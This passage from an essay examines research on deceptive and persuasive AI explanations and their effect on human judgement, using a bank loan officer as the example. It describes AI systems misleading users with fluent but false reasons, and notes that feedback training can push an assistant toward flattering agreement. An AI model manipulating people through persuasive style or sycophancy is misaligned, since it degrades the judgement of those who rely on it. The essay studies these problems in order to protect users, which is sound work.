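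Danry and colleagues report that wrong verdicts without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and that adding a reason raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines, wrong verdicts lowered belief by 1.72 points, and reasons lowered it by a further 0.72. In both cases the verdict had more than twice the effect of the explanation, but the explanation, which is meant to improve users' judgement, moved their beliefs further from the truth.

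The paper's title refers to a more surprising result, that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because false claims are more novel or emotional. Deceptive explanations may also have had more room to change the ratings. Someone who suspects that a false headline is false might rate it 2, so an honest explanation can lower her rating by one point at most, while a deceptive one can raise it by three. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and it doesn't show that lies are intrinsically more convincing.

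People had some resistance to bad reasons. When a deceptive explanation of a false headline didn't logically support its conclusion, ratings were 0.35 points lower than when it did, about as much as explanations had added on average. With true headlines, bad logic made no significant difference. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking had no clear advantage, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. A loan officer's experience might protect her better than self-rated knowledge of the news, but that isn't certain.

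*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also tested trivia and unintentionally illustrates the problem. In its example of an honest explanation, the black box in an aeroplane is matte black, and in its example of a deceptive one, the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are bright orange. The researchers had each checked the explanations independently, so unless the table contains an error, they all missed a fluent falsehood.

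In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people answers from an AI. Some answers were correct and came with ordinary explanations, while others were wrong and came with explanations designed to persuade. Participants trusted the two almost equally. The most effective misleading explanations resembled expert advice, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and the kind of reasoning people expect in the field. Trust fell sharply when the style didn't suit the subject.

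Participants were easiest to mislead on harder tasks and in fields that depend on facts, such as medicine and business. They did better in mathematics and law, perhaps because a reader can check more of an argument there without outside information. Lending is much closer to medicine and business. These results show that people had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones, but not that the explanations made them more trusting than a bare answer would have. Danry and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of that effect, though it used GPT-3, an old model, and the most plausible explanations the researchers could select. An honest bank's assistant would mislead its officers less than half the time, but it would write much better than GPT-3.

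### A loan officer talked out of a correct doubt

The officer knows that the bakery's owner has a gap in his rental record only because he lived with his parents. She rightly doubts that it should count against him. She asks the bank's assistant, which replies that a stable housing history is among the best established signs of reliability, and that lenders who make exceptions for individual circumstances tend to regret it. The reply is calm and well organised, but it contains nothing about this man and no source she could look up. She feels that she was being naive and refuses the loan.

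Suppose the assistant had instead directed her to two returned payments on page six of the baker's bank statements. She opens the page, finds the payments and refuses the loan. But they were returned because of an error at his old bank, so she has again given up a correct doubt and he has again lost a loan he should have had.

The results are the same, but in the second case the officer responded to a fact she had looked at. If page six had shown no problem, she would have kept her doubt. Other people can also correct a checkable reason if it is wrong. She can tell the owner about the payments, and he can ring his old bank and prove that it made a mistake. In the first case, she can tell him only that housing history matters, and he has already answered that point.

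One test of which kind of influence is at work is whether the assistant could have persuaded her just as easily of the opposite. It could presumably have written an equally polished paragraph about experienced lenders who look beyond crude indicators. If that paragraph would have made her approve the loan, the quality of the writing determined her decision. By this test, Fan and colleagues' results are worrying, because good and bad explanations earned nearly the same trust. The effect of logical validity in Danry and colleagues' experiment is more encouraging, because people were responding at least partly to the quality of the reasons.

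Good writing isn't suspect in itself, since a clear explanation can help the officer see the force of a good reason that she would have missed in a table of figures. She also has to take many things on trust, as the doctor does with a potassium result, but the wording of a laboratory report doesn't make the result more credible.

A consequentialist might reply that most of the officer's doubts are probably mistaken, so a tool that talks her out of them does more good than harm. Suppose she doubts 100 scores and is right about 30 of them. If she acts on every doubt, she makes 70 mistakes. If an assistant talks her out of 80 per cent of her doubts, correct and mistaken alike, she acts on 14 mistaken doubts and abandons 24 correct ones. She then makes 38 mistakes instead of 70.

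But the bank would make only 30 mistakes if it ignored her doubts altogether. If she were right about 60 of the 100, she would make 40 mistakes by herself and 56 with the assistant. An assistant that persuades people equally well of true and false things is therefore never the best choice. The bank should let the model decide when the officer's doubts are mostly wrong, and let her decide without the assistant when they are mostly right. The assistant can improve on both options only if it is better at removing mistaken doubts than correct ones, which requires her to respond to something other than fluency.

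The bank might keep the officer anyway, because the law or its customers require a human decision. But it could then reliably get her to agree, which defeats the purpose that Brand and Nannini give to explanation tools. She would still ask questions, read the answers and feel that she had made up her own mind, whereas an officer who can say only that "the AI said so" at least knows that she is deferring to it.

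If a software company trains the assistant by rewarding replies that officers rate highly, or that lead them to accept more scores, it may become more persuasive even if nobody meant it to manipulate anyone. Danry and colleagues note that training on human feedback can also push language models towards agreeing with what users already believe. The assistant might then tell an officer with a mistaken doubt that she is right. In either case, the people who chose what to reward are responsible for the result, because they could have measured whether officers' decisions improved.

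### Ways to protect her judgement

One remedy is to ground the assistant's answers in queries to the credit model, as TalkToModel does. This keeps the assistant from inventing accounts of the model, provided that the software translates the officer's question correctly, which TalkToModel often failed to do. It doesn't settle whether the officer can infer anything about the baker from a gap in his rental record.

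Grounding also doesn't stop people from deferring. The button-based chatbot from He and colleagues offered the outputs of standard explanation methods, and its users still deferred too readily. People can overrate a true statement about a model as easily as a false one if they mistake it for evidence about the applicant.

The bank could instead have the assistant present the case against its own advice. If both sides are equally well written, the officer can't choose between them on style, so she may have to consider the content. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The physicians in the study by Cabitza and others became more confident without becoming much more accurate, and the admissions experiment didn't isolate the effect of discussion. If one language model writes both cases, it may also invent facts for both.

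The evidence is somewhat better for making people think before they see the advice. Danry and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on choosing healthy food that compared three ways of limiting access to the AI's recommendations, so that participants had to rely on their own inferences. These limits made participants consider the explanations more carefully and significantly reduced over-reliance. Participants also found working this way more demanding, so officers with a long queue might look for ways around the limits.

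Recording a first opinion is not enough to protect a user's judgement. Everyone in the headline experiment rated each headline before seeing the AI's verdict, and the deceptive explanations still shifted their ratings. The officer had also formed her view of the rental gap before she consulted the assistant. Having to work on the problem for a while without the answer does seem to help, and having to write down what would change one's mind may help too.

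A recorded first opinion is still useful to the bank, because it shows how often the assistant changes officers' minds. When the bank makes a loan, it can later check whether the change was an improvement. To check the refusals too, it would have to approve a few of the loans that the assistant had talked officers out of, and see whether they were repaid.
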